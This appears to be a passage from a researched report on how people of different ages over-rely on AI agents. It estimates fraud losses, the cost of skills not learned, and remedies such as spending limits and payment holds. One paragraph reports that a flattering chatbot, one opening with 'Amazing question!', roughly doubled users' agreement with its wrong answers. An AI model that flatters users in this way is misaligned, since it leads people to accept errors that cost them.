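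### What an uncaught error costs

Fraud reports are a rough guide to how financial losses from misplaced trust vary with age, although fraud victims trusted a criminal rather than a faulty agent. AARP, a US organisation for older people, reports that the median loss in 2024 was $1,000 for victims in their seventies and about $417 for those in their twenties, a ratio of 2.4. It attributes the difference partly to older people having more to lose.

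Older people who reported fraud were less likely than younger people to have lost money. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (2025), about 74% of fraud reports from people aged 60 and over in 2024 involved no loss. They may be better at avoiding fraud, or more willing to report an attempt that failed. In *Five Fraud Stats From 2025*, people aged 19 and under lost money in 51% of their complaints, with a median loss of $189, while those aged 80 and over lost money in 21%, with a median of $1,650.

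Two rough estimates of the age ratio for u × L fall on either side of 4.4. Taking u from the portrait experiment and L from AARP's medians gives 2.7 × 2.4, or about 6.5, so older people would face more risk per head. Taking both from the fraud complaints gives

(0.21 × $1,650) ÷ (0.51 × $189) ≈ 3.6,

so younger people would. The evidence does not settle which age group has the higher risk per head, but both estimates imply that each older user has more at stake than each younger one.

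Medians are also a poor choice for L, because expected loss depends on the mean. People aged 60 and over reported 109,580 losses totaling nearly $2.4 billion, or about $22,000 each, although their median loss was $900. Losses above $100,000 made up 5% of these reports and 68% of the money lost. Relative to population, reports of six-figure losses were almost twice as common among people aged 60 and over as among younger adults, so the ratio of mean losses could be well above 2.4.

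Older adults' share of reported losses is only slightly larger for scams that use AI than for online crime as a whole. AARP's *New FBI Report* puts total reported losses for 2025 at $20.9 billion, of which people aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion, or 37%. For AI-related scams, such as calls that imitate a relative's voice, they lost $352 million of $893 million, or 39%. But victims may not know that a scammer used AI, and many never report a loss. The FTC estimates that fraud cost older adults between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion in 2024, depending on how much went unreported.

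Harm to health is harder to estimate because the surveys record use and intentions, not outcomes. A wrong answer about medication is probably more dangerous for someone who takes several drugs, but younger adults are much more likely to consult AI before seeing a doctor, according to a poll reported by PhillyVoice. A later appointment gives the doctor a chance to correct a mistake. But 14% of those who used AI for health advice did so because they could not afford a visit, and they may have nobody to catch an error. They may also have the most to lose from relying on AI too little if they would otherwise get no advice.

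### Skills not learned

Students and early-career workers can lose something even when the AI is right. A trainee who has an agent write every report gets good reports but may never learn to write one. The formula misses this loss because it counts only errors, so it needs a further term, s, for the expected cost per task of the skill not learned:

d × n × (e × u × L + s).

A skill that would add $200 a year to earnings is worth up to $8,000 to a 25-year-old with 40 working years left and up to $600 to a 62-year-old with three. Even a small s can therefore outweigh the cost of errors. In the original example, errors cost younger users $0.50 a task. If lost learning costs them another $0.50 and costs older users nothing, u × L would have to be 8.9 times as large in the older group as in the younger group, instead of 4.4 times, for the risk per head to be equal.

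The evidence on whether overreliance weakens people's skills is mostly opinion. In Pew's survey, 20% of adults under 30 thought chatbots hurt their creativity and 25% thought they helped it, but these answers don't measure what people can do without AI. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* comes closer to measuring behaviour. In its two studies, 53% and 25% of the responses from people who had requested or received advice were very similar to the AI's output, often because they had copied it word for word. People who copy get little practice in writing, but neither study tested whether anyone's skill declined.

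Lost learning would also raise u later in life, since people need to know a subject to notice subtle errors in it. However, some skills will be worth less once AI can do the work reliably, just as few people now suffer from being slow at long division. A study could estimate s by following trainees with and without AI for several years and testing them unaided.

### When better AI raises the risk

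Total losses can grow even as AI becomes more reliable. In this invented example, each user in an older age group delegates 100 tasks a year, and both the amount of checking and the number of users change as reliability improves.

| | Early agent | Better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done wrong | 10% | 2% |
| Errors that go uncaught | 20% | 60% |
| Uncaught errors per 100 tasks | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Share of the group delegating | 7% | 14% |
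| Uncaught errors per 100 adults | 14 | 16.8 |

Each task is safer, but the group has more uncaught errors in total because twice as many people delegate. If users initially miss 20% of errors, less checking can raise that share at most fivefold, so an agent that makes less than a fifth as many mistakes will leave fewer uncaught errors per task even if nobody checks its work. The loss per task could still rise if people trusted the better agent with larger sums.

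People seem to check less when they expect fewer errors. In the survey experiment by Cohn and colleagues, participants who rated an answer one point more accurate on a four-point scale had about 30% lower odds of being more inclined to verify it. Drivers' inattention and the missed alarms in Sanchez's simulation fit this pattern. But in the six-question experiment, participants whose first chatbot answer was right were no less likely to check other websites, perhaps because nobody told them it was right.

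Support is weaker for the argument that later adopters are at greater risk because they have had less practice. Older people do have less practice, as Tamura and colleagues found among their participants, but practice may do little to help people catch errors. In Yazan and colleagues' data, frequent users knew more about chatbots, which helped them when the chatbot was wrong, but they also trusted chatbots more, which hurt them. When the published correlations and coefficients are combined, these two influences almost cancel out, and the odds of a right answer are only about 5% higher for each standard deviation increase in use.

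The best-supported reason to expect growing losses among older adopters is that more of them are using AI. To find out whether they also become less likely to check its work, researchers could give new users of different ages the same agent for several months, plant occasional errors and record who catches them.

### Remedies by age or by behaviour

A remedy aimed only at people aged 65 and over would miss most of those at risk. Based on Pew's usage rates and the Census Bureau's population figures, that group makes up about 7% of daily chatbot users. Even if each older user's expected loss were 4.4 times that of a younger user, people under 65 would still bear about three-quarters of the total. An age rule would also burden careful older users and miss younger users who never check anything.

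Spending limits target the loss directly. Suppose an agent makes 90 purchases of $20 and 10 of $500. Requiring approval above $100 interrupts the user for only 10 of the 100 purchases but covers 74% of the money. The limit protects people only if they look before they approve, and it does little against a persuasive scam. The FTC describes schemes in which victims move their savings because someone has convinced them that their accounts are in danger, and those victims would approve the payment too.

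Making actions reversible helps even when the user notices the mistake only afterwards. In 2024 an FBI team and its partner banks tried to freeze transfers in 2,651 incidents and stopped $469 million of the $651.5 million involved, or 72%. In one incident, an older person wired $49,500 after calling a fake Microsoft help desk but reported it quickly, and the bank froze the full amount. These were all reported cases, so the success rate for all fraud is surely lower. Still, an agent that held large payments for a day would give people of any age the same chance to change their minds.

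Evidence on prompts to verify is mixed. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews research in which people relied less on AI when checking was easier than doing the task alone, and in which expressions of uncertainty reduced overreliance, depending on the wording. It also describes source links as encouraging verification. In *The Decision to Verify*, however, only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants opened came from the chatbot's links. Visiting non-AI pages did not make their answers more accurate, though the questions were ones on which web sources tend to mislead. Consulting another AI tool was associated with better accuracy. A prompt is therefore more likely to work if it gives the user something specific to confirm, such as the date and price of a flight, than if it tells them to check the answer.

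A chatbot's manner can also affect overreliance. Some participants in that experiment had a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. When it was wrong, their odds of agreeing with it were about twice those of people with a neutral chatbot. Toning down the friendliness takes no extra time for users and doesn't require knowing their age.

Training helps people a little in telling real media from fakes. *What you see is not what you get anymore* cites experiments in which accuracy at classifying real and AI-generated faces rose from 48.2% to 59% after people had studied typical flaws. General technical skill also gives little protection. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a study of 1,768 people judging audio, only those who rated themselves experts did better than the rest, by about four percentage points. Listeners were also worse at recognising genuine speech than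 at spotting most kinds of fake. Warnings can replace overreliance with underreliance if they make people too suspicious, for example by leading someone to hang up on a real grandchild.

The case for designing help specifically for older people is strongest where they face different kinds of risk from younger adults. People aged 60 and over were five times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to a tech-support scam, but less likely to report losses from online shopping. Among those aged 80 and over, losses most often began with a phone call. Older people therefore need warnings about tech-support and phone scams more than a general warning about shopping fraud.

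Such help can be offered without treating older people as incompetent. The FTC's Pass It On campaign presents them as experienced people who can protect others, and gives them material about scams to share with family and friends. It has distributed more than 23.5 million items, which measures its reach but not the losses it prevented. A setting labelled for seniors that limits what an agent may do would be harder to justify, because it could deter capable users and would still apply to someone who checks every answer. Age is more useful for deciding where to offer help and which examples to use than for deciding how much control a person should have.

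Relatives can provide some of that help. Someone else filed about 16% of the fraud reports for people aged 80 and over, compared with 2% to 4% for people under 70, and the median loss in those reports was $6,000. An agent could let any user name a person to receive an alert before a large payment goes through. Many older people might choose this, and so might younger people who know they don't read what they approve.
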